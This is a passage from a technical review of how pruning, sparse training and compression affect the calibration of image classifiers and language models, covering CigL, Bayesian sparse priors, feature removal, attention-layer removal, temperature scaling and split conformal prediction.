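The low ECE at 99% sparsity on CIFAR-100 is probably of little practical use. In a finer series of sparsities on the same dataset, ECE rose up to about 95% sparsity while accuracy stayed close to the dense network's. Beyond that, accuracy dropped sharply, reaching 23.5% at 99.9% sparsity, and ECE fell before rising again. Calibration was therefore worst near the highest sparsity that preserves accuracy, which is the one a user would want.

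Lei and colleagues argue that missing connections block paths that training could take, so the network gets stuck in poor solutions. This could explain why a sparse network fits the data less well, but it doesn't by itself explain why the network should be more confident.

Their own results also show that sparse training doesn't always make overconfidence worse as sparsity increases. They trained a Wide ResNet, much smaller than ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 with RigL, which activates the weights with the largest gradients instead of random ones. The network's ECE fell from 0.032 at 80% sparsity to 0.015 at 99%, while its accuracy fell from 93.1% to 83.8%.

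Lottery tickets may differ in calibration from networks trained sparse from the start. Lei and colleagues cite a comparison by Chen and colleagues at 79% sparsity, in which the tickets were better calibrated than the dense network but the networks trained sparse from the start were not. Tickets are retrained repeatedly, which gives them more time to reach a good solution.

### Random masks and averaged weights

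To reduce the overconfidence, Lei and colleagues added a second, random mask to RigL. Their method, CigL, works as follows:

1. Start with a randomly initialised sparse network at the target sparsity, say 95%. The main mask marks which weights are active.
2. At regular intervals, drop the smallest active weights and activate the inactive ones with the largest gradients, as in RigL.
3. At every training step, draw a random mask that switches off about 10% of the active weights for that step only.
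4. Near the end of training, stop changing the main mask. After each epoch, save a copy of the weights with the current random mask applied.
5. Average the copies, weight by weight, to get one network.

With $S$ saved copies $W^{(s)}$ and random masks $Z^{(s)}$, the final weights are

$$W = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} Z^{(s)} \odot W^{(s)}$$

All the copies share the main mask, so their average is as sparse as each copy and takes no more compute to run. Lei and colleagues prove that this training approximates a Bayesian model, which is a reason to expect better calibration but doesn't guarantee it.

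These are the results on CIFAR-10. The last column is for RigL with Monte Carlo dropout, which draws several random masks at prediction time and averages the predictions.

| Network | Sparsity | Accuracy, RigL | Accuracy, CigL | ECE, RigL | ECE, CigL | ECE, RigL with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80% | 94.0% | 94.8% | 0.042 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-50 | 90% | 93.8% | 94.6% | 0.044 | 0.036 | 0.020 |
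| ResNet-50 | 95% | 93.2% | 94.2% | 0.050 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| ResNet-50 | 99% | 91.3% | 92.4% | 0.057 | 0.030 | 0.053 |
| Wide ResNet | 80% | 93.1% | 94.0% | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Wide ResNet | 90% | 92.3% | 93.1% | 0.027 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| Wide ResNet | 95% | 91.0% | 91.3% | 0.024 | 0.013 | 0.038 |
| Wide ResNet | 99% | 83.8% | 84.0% | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.150 |

CigL reduced ECE in every case, by as much as 48%. But for ResNet-50 at 80% to 95% sparsity, most of the improvement seems to come from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. If the networks are overconfident in every bin, their average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. By that estimate, average confidence at 80% sparsity is about 98.3% for both RigL and CigL. CigL clearly lowers confidence only at 99% sparsity, from about 97.0% to 95.4%.

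The same calculation gives a stranger result on CIFAR-100. At 80% sparsity, CigL raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 4.8 points but lowered its ECE by only 0.1, so average confidence must have risen by nearly as much as accuracy. At 95% sparsity, accuracy rose by 3.8 points and ECE fell by 3.4. (Another table in the paper gives different ECE reductions for CIFAR-100, but they match the Wide ResNet's reductions on CIFAR-10 exactly and are probably mislabelled.)

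CigL also seems to reverse the calibration loss from sparse training, but it improves little on the dense model. On CIFAR-10, the dense ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.038, and CigL's ECE was between 0.036 and 0.039 at 80% to 95% sparsity. Lei and colleagues also trained a dense Wide ResNet with CigL, but they report only its accuracy. The random mask and averaging might have improved its calibration too.

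The random mask matters more for calibration than the averaging does. Without the mask, accuracy was still higher than RigL's, but the Wide ResNet's ECE was 0.002 to 0.015 higher too. Weight averaging also helps, since replacing it with averaged predictions lowered accuracy and raised ECE at 95% and 99% sparsity. An earlier method, from *Superposing Many Tickets into One* (2022), combines several sparse networks into one. Lei and colleagues found that it reduced ResNet-50's ECE on CIFAR-10 by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.0067 to 0.0119 for CigL. Ni and colleagues also use random masks, in a two-stage training method meant to correct both underconfidence and overconfidence.

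Monte Carlo dropout gave better calibration than CigL in five of the eight cases, by a wide margin for ResNet-50 at 95% sparsity. But it failed at 99%, where switching off further weights does more damage. It was also less accurate than CigL in every case, and it requires running the network several times for each input.

Lei and colleagues also compared CigL with temperature-scaled RigL networks. They report that CigL usually had the lower ECE, but they show this only in a plot. The result is surprising because temperature scaling left a dense ResNet-50 with an ECE of 1.14% on CIFAR-10 in the *Target-Agnostic Calibration* study, whereas CigL's best value for that architecture is 2.98%. The networks differ in sparsity and training, so this doesn't prove an error, but exact ECE values are needed to check the result. Lei and colleagues did not compare RigL, CigL and dense networks after recalibrating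 all three.

### A Bayesian prior that removes weights

Yan Sun, Wenjun Xiong and Faming Liang build the Bayesian idea into the pruning itself in *Sparse Deep Learning*. Before seeing any data, they assume that each weight $w$ comes from one of two normal distributions centred on zero:

$$w \sim \lambda\,N(0,\sigma_1^2) + (1-\lambda)\,N(0,\sigma_0^2)$$

The narrow distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma_0$, represents weights that are effectively zero, and the wide one, with $\sigma_1$, represents weights the network needs. The method has four steps:

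1. Train a large dense network in the ordinary way.
2. Continue training with some random noise while gradually strengthening the influence of the prior and shrinking $\sigma_0$. This pushes unneeded weights towards zero.
3. Remove every weight that more probably came from the narrow distribution.
4. Train the remaining weights further without the prior.

The rule in step 3 amounts to keeping a weight only if

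$$|w| > \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_0\sigma_1}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2-\sigma_0^2}}\sqrt{\log\left(\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}\right)}$$

With made-up values of $\sigma_0 = 0.01$, $\sigma_1 = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the threshold is about 0.037. This is still magnitude pruning, but the prior sets the threshold and has already changed the weights before pruning.

The paper's full title calls the framework "immune to" miscalibration. According to the theorems behind this claim, if a sparse network can approximate the true relationship well, the uncertainty in a prediction approaches a normal distribution with a calculable spread as the training data grow. Sun and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data in which only five of 2,000 input variables affected the outcome. The method selected exactly those five, and its 95% prediction intervals contained the outcome 94.7%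 of the time. An unregularised dense network fitted the training data almost perfectly but had a mean squared error of 16.9 on new data, compared with 2.4 for the sparse network. Most of the weights are superfluous in that problem, which may not be true of an image classifier.

They also pruned ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The "pruning ratio" in their tables is the share of weights kept, since it is 100% for the dense networks. Ratios of about 5%, 10% and 20% therefore mean sparsities of about 95%, 90% and 80%, not the sparsities of up to 20% that Mitra and colleagues describe. The comparison includes both DPF (dynamic pruning with feedback), which is an existing pruning method without the prior, and a Bayesian version that averages 75 networks from late in training.

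| Network and sparsity | Measure | Dense | DPF | Prior, one network | Prior, average of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 80% | ECE | 0.026 | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| | NLL | 0.228 | 0.287 | 0.244 | 0.232 |
| ResNet-20, 90% | ECE | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| | NLL | 0.228 | 0.283 | 0.262 | 0.253 |
| ResNet-32, 90% | ECE | 0.026 | 0.036 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
| | NLL | 0.204 | 0.268 | 0.222 | 0.212 |
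| ResNet-32, 95% | ECE | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| | NLL | 0.204 | 0.292 | 0.268 | 0.259 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that making a network sparse is a useful way to improve its calibration. The DPF results contradict this, because those networks are as sparse as the others yet have a higher ECE than the dense network in every row. The improvement seems to come from the Bayesian procedure. Averaging accounts for 0.005 to 0.006 of the reduction in ECE. Averaging several dense networks might have a similar effect, but the study did not include a dense network trained with the prior or averaged in this way.

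The dense network also has the best NLL in every row. The sparse networks trained with the prior were 0.4 to 2.6 points less accurate, so they probably lost refinement while their top-label calibration improved. Temperature scaling would lower the dense network's NLL or leave it unchanged. The sparse networks could match the dense network after recalibration only if their NLL fell by more, which is unlikely because their ECE is already lower.

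### Ensembles of sparse networks

Averaging separately trained sparse networks can greatly improve calibration, but not on every dataset. *NeuroTrails* (2025) compares several such ensembles, using some results from earlier papers. On CIFAR-100, three networks trained at 80% sparsity had a combined ECE of 0.018, compared with 0.086 for one dense network and 0.042 for three dense ones. On ImageNet, two networks at 80% sparsity had an ECE of 0.060, worse than one dense network (0.039) or four (0.031), even though their NLL was better than the single dense network's (0.914 against 0.943). The paper's own method, in which three sparse networks share their early layers, had an ECE of 0.038 on ImageNet, about the same as one dense network. Averaging tends to lower confidence when the networks disagree, which helps if they are overconfident but can cause underconfidence if they aren't. The CIFAR-100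 result therefore reflects averaging as well as sparsity. Ensembles can also require more computation. For example, FreeTickets, an ensemble of sparse networks described in *Superposing Many Tickets into One*, needs extra training time and a separate run of each network for every prediction.

### Removing extreme features

Noh, Park and Ham (2026) use pruning as a post-hoc calibration method in *FVR* (feature variance reduction). FVR removes features, the values a network computes internally for an input, whereas ordinary pruning removes weights or filters.

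The idea for FVR came from comparing networks trained by ordinary methods with networks trained to be well calibrated, whose features had much smaller variance and skewness. Noh and colleagues infer that poorly calibrated networks tend to have a few extremely high activations, and that these are the main cause of their overconfident predictions. FVR removes the overly activated features from a trained network, then adjusts the pruned features to recover accuracy.

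A small invented example shows how this differs from temperature scaling. Suppose a two-class network adds up four features, and the sum is the log-odds of the positive class:

| Input | Features | Original confidence | Without features above 1 | With features capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 3.0 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Input A's confidence is high because of a single extreme feature, so removing that feature lowers A's confidence sharply and does not change input B's. Temperature scaling would lower both and keep A's confidence higher than B's. Removing the feature is the better correction if predictions that depend on one extreme feature are wrong more often than others.

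The last column follows the approach of *Feature Clipping for Uncertainty Calibration* (2024), which caps large feature values, at 0.15 in one illustration, instead of removing them. The paper reports that inputs with high calibration error have more extreme feature values than inputs with low calibration error, which fits the explanation behind FVR. Clipping removes more information from the high-error inputs and keeps as much as possible from the low-error ones.

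Noh and colleagues report that FVR largely outperforms current post-hoc methods, a group that includes temperature scaling, and competes with methods that calibrate a network during training. This is the most direct evidence that some form of pruning can beat ordinary recalibration. But it is weak evidence that pruning for compression improves calibration, because FVR removes the largest activations while magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. If extreme features make a network overconfident, the network could lose most of its weights and still keep those features.

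FVR changes internal features, so it could reduce refinement error, which temperature scaling can't do. It could also increase refinement error, because an extreme feature may be the network's best evidence for a class. ECE alone would not show either effect.

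## Experiments on pruned language models

Pruning has improved calibration less reliably in language models than in image classifiers. In the most detailed study, removing a few attention layers improved calibration almost as often as it harmed it, and removing more layers usually made it worse. The comparison with image classifiers is imperfect because researchers have to construct a confidence score from a language model's predictions about text, and they usually prune these models without retraining them.

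### Reading confidence from a language model

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a longer text. For a question with several answer options, researchers can compute the log-probability of each option as a continuation of the question, then apply softmax to these scores as if they were logits. ECE and the Brier score then work as they do for any classifier. But the length of the options can distort the result. Suppose one option has two tokens and the other has four, and the model gives each token a probability of 0.3. The options then have probabilities of 0.09 and 0.0081, so softmax gives the shorter one a confidence of 0.92. Dividing each option's log-probability by its number of tokens would give the two options equal confidence.

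Open questions have no list of options. For these, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, use the length-normalised sequence probability, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the $T$ tokens in the model's answer:

$$\text{conf} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T}$$

Long answers would nearly always get low confidence without the root, but taking it means that several near-certain tokens can give an answer high confidence even when another token is doubtful. If the first token of an answer determines the city and has probability 0.3, and the three tokens that complete the name have probability 0.99 each, the whole answer has a probability of 0.29 but a normalised confidence of 0.73.

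The two measures also behave differently when pruning ruins a model. With two options, confidence can't fall below 0.5, so a model that can no longer answer may look badly overconfident. Sequence probability can fall almost to zero along with accuracy, which produces a low ECE.

### Pruning without retraining

One-shot methods remove weights from a finished language model and leave out fine-tuning. They differ in what they remove and in whether they adjust the rest:

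- **Magnitude pruning** removes the smallest weights and needs no data.
- **Wanda** multiplies each weight's absolute value by the typical size of the input it acts on, measured on a pruning sample. A weight of 0.1 on an input of size 10 scores 1, while a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1 scores 0.5. Wanda would remove the second weight first, and magnitude pruning the first.
- **SparseGPT** also adjusts the surviving weights so that each layer's output on the pruning sample changes as little as possible. If two inputs are always equal, for example, it can remove one weight and add its value to the other without changing the output.
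- **Layer removal** deletes whole layers, usually those whose output is most similar to their input. This is possible because each layer adds its result to its input, so the input can pass straight to the next layer.

Pruning a language model without retraining it can sharply reduce its accuracy. *UniComp* (2026) reports that pruning Llama-3.1-8B to 50% sparsity with Wanda lowered its accuracy from 61.4% to 40.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 76.8% to 19.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If the model's average confidence on MMLU stayed the same, the difference between its confidence and its accuracy would shift by about 21 percentage points toward overconfidence.

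The choice of pruning sample also affects accuracy, especially with SparseGPT. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* found that, at 60% sparsity, Llama-3.1-8B's benchmark score ranged from 40.0 to 58.8 with SparseGPT depending on the sample, but only from 34.0 to 38.5 with Wanda. The worst sample for SparseGPT was C4, a collection of web text. The two studies described next both took their pruning samples from C4, so another sample might have preserved more accuracy.

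### Removing up to 16 attention layers

In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Pietro Tropeano and colleagues removed attention layers from language models and measured calibration at every step. Attention layers bring information from earlier tokens into the processing of the current one. The team tested Mistral 7B, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, which have 32 attention layers each, and the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen-3, which have 36. They left the MLP layers, the other main kind, in place because earlier work had found that removing even four of them could ruin a model.

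They removed one attention layer at a time, starting with the one that changed its input least, and measured ECE with ten equal-width bins after each removal. The eight datasets cover multiple-choice questions (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), the sentiment of tweets and film reviews (TweetEval, Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2), and whether one sentence follows from another (RTE).

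Attention layers contain a minority of the weights, so removing 16 of them cuts only about 9% of Mistral's parameters and 16% of Llama-2's, based on the models' published dimensions.

These are some of the results with 0, 8 and 16 layers removed:

| Model and dataset | Accuracy (0, 8, 16) | ECE (0, 8, 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ARC Easy | 0.809, 0.798, 0.592 | 0.077, 0.089, 0.205 |
| Llama-2, BoolQ | 0.777, 0.765, 0.646 | 0.029, 0.071, 0.034 |
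| Llama-3, BoolQ | 0.821, 0.823, 0.807 | 0.060, 0.070, 0.121 |
| Llama-3, SST-2 | 0.776, 0.763, 0.491 | 0.158, 0.148, 0.383 |
| Qwen-3 8B, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.883, 0.879, 0.796 | 0.090, 0.073, 0.056 |
| Qwen-3 8B, SST-2 | 0.919, 0.913, 0.843 | 0.058, 0.041, 0.040 |
| Qwen-3 4B, SST-2 | 0.899, 0.884, 0.509 | 0.088, 0.037, 0.461 |

Tropeano and colleagues conclude that pruning worsened calibration in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset: all eight datasets for Llama-2, seven each for Mistral and Llama-3, five for Qwen-3 4B and four for Qwen-3 8B. This count summarises results across all pruning levels, but their full tables show less harm from light pruning. With eight layers removed, ECE was higher than the dense model's in 22 combinations, lower in 17 and equal in one, and it differed by no more than 0.02 in 24 of the 40. ECE was higher than the dense model's in 24 combinations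 with 12 layers removed and in 31 with 16 removed. The harm therefore comes mostly from heavier pruning, which usually lowers accuracy as well.

There are exceptions in both directions. Removing 16 layers from Llama-3 doubled its ECE on BoolQ, although its accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points. The best result for pruning came from Qwen-3 4B on SST-2, where removing 13 layers left accuracy unchanged at 0.899 and cut ECE from 0.088 to 0.023. A perfectly calibrated model with this accuracy would score about 0.02 by chance on the dataset's 872 reviews, so 0.023 is close to the lowest ECE this test could show.

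The benefit disappeared after three more removals. Accuracy on SST-2 fell to 0.509, about the level of guessing, and ECE rose to 0.461. With only two options, a calibration error that large implies an average confidence of about 97%. On Rotten Tomatoes, the same model's ECE fell from 0.124 to 0.044 after 13 removals, then rose to 0.398 after 16.

### Accuracy changed more than confidence

The study doesn't report average confidence, but accuracy plus ECE gives a good estimate of it if a model is overconfident in every bin. Overconfidence in every bin is a reasonable assumption for ARC Challenge, because all five pruned models had an ECE higher than their accuracy, which can't happen through underconfidence alone.

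| Model, on ARC Challenge | Accuracy, dense and with 16 removed | ECE, dense and with 16 removed | Estimated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.434, 0.365 | 0.366, 0.436 | 0.80, 0.80 |
| Mistral | 0.504, 0.373 | 0.313, 0.413 | 0.82, 0.79 |
| Llama-3 | 0.513, 0.331 | 0.306, 0.458 | 0.82, 0.79 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.558, 0.373 | 0.333, 0.485 | 0.89, 0.86 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.508, 0.340 | 0.391, 0.502 | 0.90, 0.84 |

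Pruning reduced the five models' accuracy by 7 to 19 points. It also lowered estimated confidence in four of them, as expected from the argument for pruning, but by at most 6 points.

On the sentiment datasets, some dense models were underconfident. Mistral's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes was 0.858 and its ECE was 0.226. Overconfidence alone can't produce an ECE above the error rate of 0.142, so the model must have been underconfident on many reviews. If it was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 0.63.

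Removing a single layer from Mistral appeared to move its calibration in the opposite direction from its accuracy. On Rotten Tomatoes, accuracy fell by eight points and ECE fell by nine. On SST-2, the same removal raised accuracy from 0.689 to 0.790 and ECE from 0.105 to 0.213. Estimated average confidence moved by about one point in both cases.

The published figures don't always show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Llama-3's result on BoolQ could mean that its average confidence rose from 88% to 93% or that it fell from 76% to 69%. A fall seems more likely, because it implies a fairly steady decline over the last few removals, whereas a rise would require confidence to drop by about ten points and then recover. If confidence did fall, the model was already underconfident, and its calibration got worse because pruning lowered its confidence further without making it much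 less accurate.

Tropeano and colleagues suggest that Qwen's calibration improved on sentiment because its confidence and accuracy both fell and the gap between them shrank. The TweetEval results are consistent with this. The 8B model's accuracy dropped from 0.656 to 0.559 and its ECE from 0.280 to 0.210. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell by 17 points, while its accuracy fell by about 10 points.

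### Calibration that rises and falls with sparsity

Calibration often changed direction as pruning continued. Mistral on TweetEval is an extreme case:

| Layers removed | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.457 | 0.434 | 0.490 | 0.455 | 0.520 | 0.586 | 0.490 |
| ECE | 0.195 | 0.266 | 0.138 | 0.326 | 0.130 | 0.009 | 0.076 |

Removing the tenth layer cut ECE by almost 0.2. Tropeano and colleagues saw calibration fluctuate without matching changes in accuracy in all 15 combinations of model and sentiment dataset, but in only 5 of 15 for multiple-choice questions. They think short answers are the main reason. A sentiment label may be a single token, so a small disturbance to that token changes the whole score. Over a longer answer, disturbances partly average out.

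Weak dense models may also contribute. Llama-2 scored 49.4% on SST-2 before pruning and 49.1% after almost every removal, so it was probably giving nearly every review the same answer. Its ECE rose from 0.250 to 0.391, but the confidence scores of a model that can't do the task are of little use even before pruning. The study used one prompt per dataset, and a better prompt might have produced a steadier baseline. Some fluctuations on RTE could be noise, since even a perfectly calibrated model could easily have a measured ECE of 0.03 to 0.05 on only 277 examples.

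Shihab and colleagues also warn, citing earlier work, that reliability can change non-monotonically with sparsity. They therefore measured it at every sparsity level they report instead of interpolating.

These reversals complicate a recommendation in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* to monitor calibration during pruning and use it to decide when to stop. Mistral's ECE on TweetEval rose to 0.234 after the first removal, so a rule that stopped at the first increase would have missed the model with 13 layers removed, which was more accurate and far better calibrated than the dense model. But the pruned model's low ECE could be partly due to chance, so anyone choosing it for that reason would need to check its calibration on a fresh test set.

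### Confidence in answers that pruning made wrong

Wu and colleagues asked how confident a compressed model is when it wrongly answers a question that the original got right. They applied four quantisation methods and seven pruning methods, including the four described above, to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They did not fine-tune any of the pruned models.

The main test was PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions. An answer counts as correct if it contains an accepted name. Llama answered 26% of the questions correctly before compression.

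Even mild compression changed many answers. The loss rate is the share of previously correct answers that became wrong:

| Compression of Llama-3.1-8B | Loss rate | Median confidence in the lost answers (obscure, middling and well-known subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantisation (GPTQ) | 22.3% | 0.50, 0.56, 0.60 |
| Wanda, 30% sparsity | 22.6% | 0.51, 0.53, 0.59 |
| ShortGPT, 5% of blocks removed | 35.0% | 0.46, 0.49, 0.51 |

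ShortGPT removes whole blocks, each containing an attention layer and an MLP layer. Heavier pruning did much more damage. Wanda's loss rate rose from 54.7% at 50% sparsity to 98.7% at 70%. The results also varied between models and methods, with the mildest setting of each method losing between 7.5% and 56.5% of the correct answers across all three models.

Wu and colleagues corrected the confidences in the table with isotonic regression, fitted separately for each compressed model on 20% of the questions, and measured the results on the other 80%. The figures therefore can't show whether compression made the models' raw confidence scores better or worse calibrated.

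The correction also changes how to interpret a confidence of 0.5, which Wu and colleagues call overconfidence. When a model is well calibrated, about half of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.5 are wrong. The lost answers are all wrong because the researchers selected them for being wrong, so even a perfectly calibrated model could produce the same medians.

The finding still matters for anyone who uses confidence to catch mistakes. After recalibration, a model's average confidence should be close to its accuracy, which was 26% for the dense Llama. The lost answers have confidences around 0.5, so they are among the compressed model's more confident answers. A rule that sends the least confident half of the answers to a human would probably miss most of them. To show that pruning made this problem worse, the study would also need to report the dense model's confidence in its own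 wrong answers.

Heavier pruning didn't always lower confidence in lost answers. When ShortGPT removed 15% of Qwen's blocks instead of 10%, median confidence in lost answers about obscure subjects rose from 0.62 to 0.72, and the loss rate rose from 58.3% to 61.2%.

Compressed models usually had lower ECE than their dense counterparts. This was true in 100 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting on PopQA, and in 95 of 105 on a second set of factual questions. Both the dense and compressed models had been calibrated with isotonic regression, so there was little error left to remove, and the largest reduction on PopQA was 2.5 percentage points. Some of the largest reductions came from models whose accuracy and confidence had both collapsed, which can produce a low ECE because the metric measures only the gap between the two. For example, Llama pruned with Wanda to 70% sparsity answered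 0.5% of the questions correctly. Wu and colleagues say that the lower ECE doesn't establish better reliability.

### Quantisation

Quantisation often harms calibration too, but it saves more memory for a similar loss of knowledge. In the table above, 4-bit GPTQ and 30% sparsity have nearly the same loss rate, although going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the weights by about 75%. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, tested standard 4-bit methods on eight models and nine datasets. Depending on the method, ECE was worse than at full precision in 58% to 67% of cases, and the Brier score in 78% to 86%. Quantisation may have less effect on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, compared one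 Llama model at about five bits and at 16. The four subject areas tested kept the same ranking on this measure, but there was a 1 in 24 chance of that happening at random.

### Why the results differ from those on image classifiers

The lack of fine-tuning is the most convincing explanation for the multiple-choice results. Mitra and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned image classifiers for 40 epochs, so accuracy and confidence could both readjust. The language models were not fine-tuned, and on ARC Challenge their accuracy fell while their confidence stayed high. Misra and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they moved pruned image classifiers to new tasks with the weights fixed. A direct test would be to fine-tune the dense and pruned versions of a language model on the same data and compare them before and after. This could also show whether fine-tuning brings back overconfidence.

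Calibration before pruning explains more of the sentiment results. Mistral and Llama-3 were underconfident on film reviews, so lowering their confidence could only make their calibration worse, while Qwen was probably overconfident, so lowering its confidence could help. This matches the pattern in image classifiers, where pruning improved calibration when it lowered an overconfident network's confidence. But initial overconfidence doesn't guarantee an improvement, since all five language models were overconfident on ARC Challenge and pruning worsened the calibration of every one.

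How confidence is measured probably affects the size of the errors more than it affects the gap between dense and pruned models, since both are measured the same way. Dense Mistral had an ECE of 0.466 on OpenBookQA, far higher than the values typical of image classifiers. Option length may be partly responsible if the study summed token log-probabilities without correcting for it, which the paper doesn't specify. Language models are also trained to predict text rather than to choose among a fixed set of classes, as image classifiers are, so their probabilities for a few answer options are a by-product.

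The type of pruning also differs. The clearest improvements in image classifiers came from removing small individual weights or selected filters, not entire layers. Tropeano and colleagues limit their conclusions to layer removal and say that Wanda and SparseGPT might behave differently. Wu and colleagues tested both methods, but they applied an isotonic correction, so their results do not show how pruning affected the raw confidence scores.

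## Recalibrating a pruned network

To test fairly whether a benefit of pruning survives recalibration, a study needs four measurements: the dense and the pruned network, each before and after temperature scaling. These ECE values are invented:

| | Before temperature scaling | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Pruned | 0.030 | 0.012 |

Pruning seems to cut ECE by 40% before temperature scaling. After scaling, the pruned and unpruned networks have the same ECE, so pruning gave no calibration benefit beyond what fitting a single temperature parameter provides.

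Each network needs its own temperature. Suppose a dense two-class network assigns log-odds of 4.0 to an input. The correct value is 2.5, and the fitted temperature is 1.6. If pruning has shrunk the log-odds to 2.5, the pruned network's confidence of 0.92 is right. Reusing the dense network's temperature would lower it to 0.83 and make a well-calibrated network underconfident.

### How much of the test researchers have done

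No published study of pruning appears to report the calibration of both the dense and the pruned network before and after post-hoc correction. Most of the work on image classifiers reports only the values before correction. Wu and colleagues compared dense and pruned language models only after isotonic regression. Lei and colleagues compared temperature-scaled sparse networks with their own method, but not with a temperature-scaled dense network.

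Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, come closest to testing recalibration after pruning. They deleted layers from Laya, a language encoder with 421 million parameters that takes a text, a question and several options and assigns each option a probability. Removing the top six layers changed only 0.9% of Laya's decisions on 1,221 synthetic items like those it was trained on, but raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 5.9% to 39.2%. A single temperature fitted on labelled items reduced ECE to 2.8%.

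With a temperature of its own, the full model could well drop from its original 5.9% to below 3%, but the paper's main results don't include that figure. The 2.8% therefore doesn't show that deleting layers halves the calibration error. The results do show that pruning can cause a very large calibration error that is almost entirely due to scale, so a high ECE after pruning, like a low one, is a poor guide to the recalibrated network's ECE.

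The repair worked less well on 273 items with an unfamiliar set of questions and options, where ECE was still 14.8%. A temperature fitted without labels did better there (7.1%), though slightly worse on the familiar items (3.6%). Temperature scaling also can't restore decisions that pruning has changed. Removing 12 layers changed 44% of Laya's decisions on familiar items. Khan and Tiwari reduced this to 9% by training the shortened model for two epochs to imitate the full one, but 45% of decisions still differed on public benchmark questions.

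Some evidence from unpruned networks suggests that recalibration reduces differences in calibration between models. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) found that temperature scaling helped the worst models most and narrowed their gap to the best. The ranking of architectures stayed similar, however, whereas Tao and colleagues found almost no relation between ECE ranks before and after scaling. The networks in that study were all variants of one template, so the differences between them may have been small enough for noise to change their order. A pruned network and its dense original are also similar, so a small calibration advantage for either one may not survive recalibration.

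### Pruning can change refinement error

Two networks with equal ECE after recalibration can still differ in refinement error, which reflects how well their outputs separate the classes. Recalibration can't reduce this error because it only transforms the network's outputs. Pruning may raise or lower it because it changes the computation that produces those outputs. Two inputs that received the same probabilities from the dense network may receive different ones from the pruned network, or the other way round. Removing weights that fitted accidents of the training data could separate the classes better, while removing useful weights would separate them less well.

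A proper score mixes this effect with calibration. In the following invented example, both pruned networks have a better Brier score than the dense one:

| Network | Brier score | Calibration error | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.120 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| Pruned, version A | 0.116 | 0.002 | 0.114 |
| Pruned, version B | 0.113 | 0.013 | 0.100 |

Version A is better calibrated than the dense network, but after perfect recalibration its Brier score would be 0.114, worse than the dense network's 0.110. Version B is worse calibrated than the dense network but would have the better score after recalibration. Pruning can therefore improve the Brier score whether calibration gets better or worse, and the improvement doesn't show which network to deploy.

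Version B is most plausible where the dense network has memorised wrong labels, since pruned networks were more accurate in those experiments. Version A would fit a network that pruning has made less confident and slightly less accurate. A study can tell the two apart by comparing the dense and pruned networks' Brier scores after temperature scaling. Since both networks see the same test images, the study should compare their scores image by image, which removes the variation from some images being harder than others.

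### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of a probability, gives another way to compare networks after recalibration. The rate at which the sets contain the true label is called the coverage. The split version works with any classifier:

1. Freeze the network and set aside $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training, pruning or choosing the sparsity.
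2. For each one, compute a score that is low when the true label fits well. A common choice is $s = -\log p_y$, the NLL of that single example.
3. For an error rate of $\alpha$, let $q$ be the $k$-th smallest score, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most $q$.

With 99 examples and a target of 90%, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 2.30, a label needs a probability of at least 0.10 to enter the set. An input with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.06 then gets a set of two labels.

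The guarantee follows from counting. If the new example comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the lowest 90 places, and when it does, the set contains the true label. This argument holds regardless of how good the network is or how it was pruned.

The coverage guarantee holds only on average over all inputs. If a rare class makes up 10% of cases, coverage could be 45% for that class and 95% for the rest and still average 90%. The guarantee does not hold if the distribution of inputs changes after calibration, or if the calibration examples were also used to select the network.

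Average set size at equal coverage measures roughly the same loss as refinement error. Each network gets its own threshold $q$, so comparing the set sizes of a dense and a pruned network amounts to comparing the networks after recalibration.

### Set sizes after pruning and retraining

In *Pruning neural networks for inductive conformal prediction*, Zhao and Bellotti (2022) made this comparison with small, fully connected networks. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes in ten classes) and Covtype (seven types of forest described by map data), with a coverage target of 99%.

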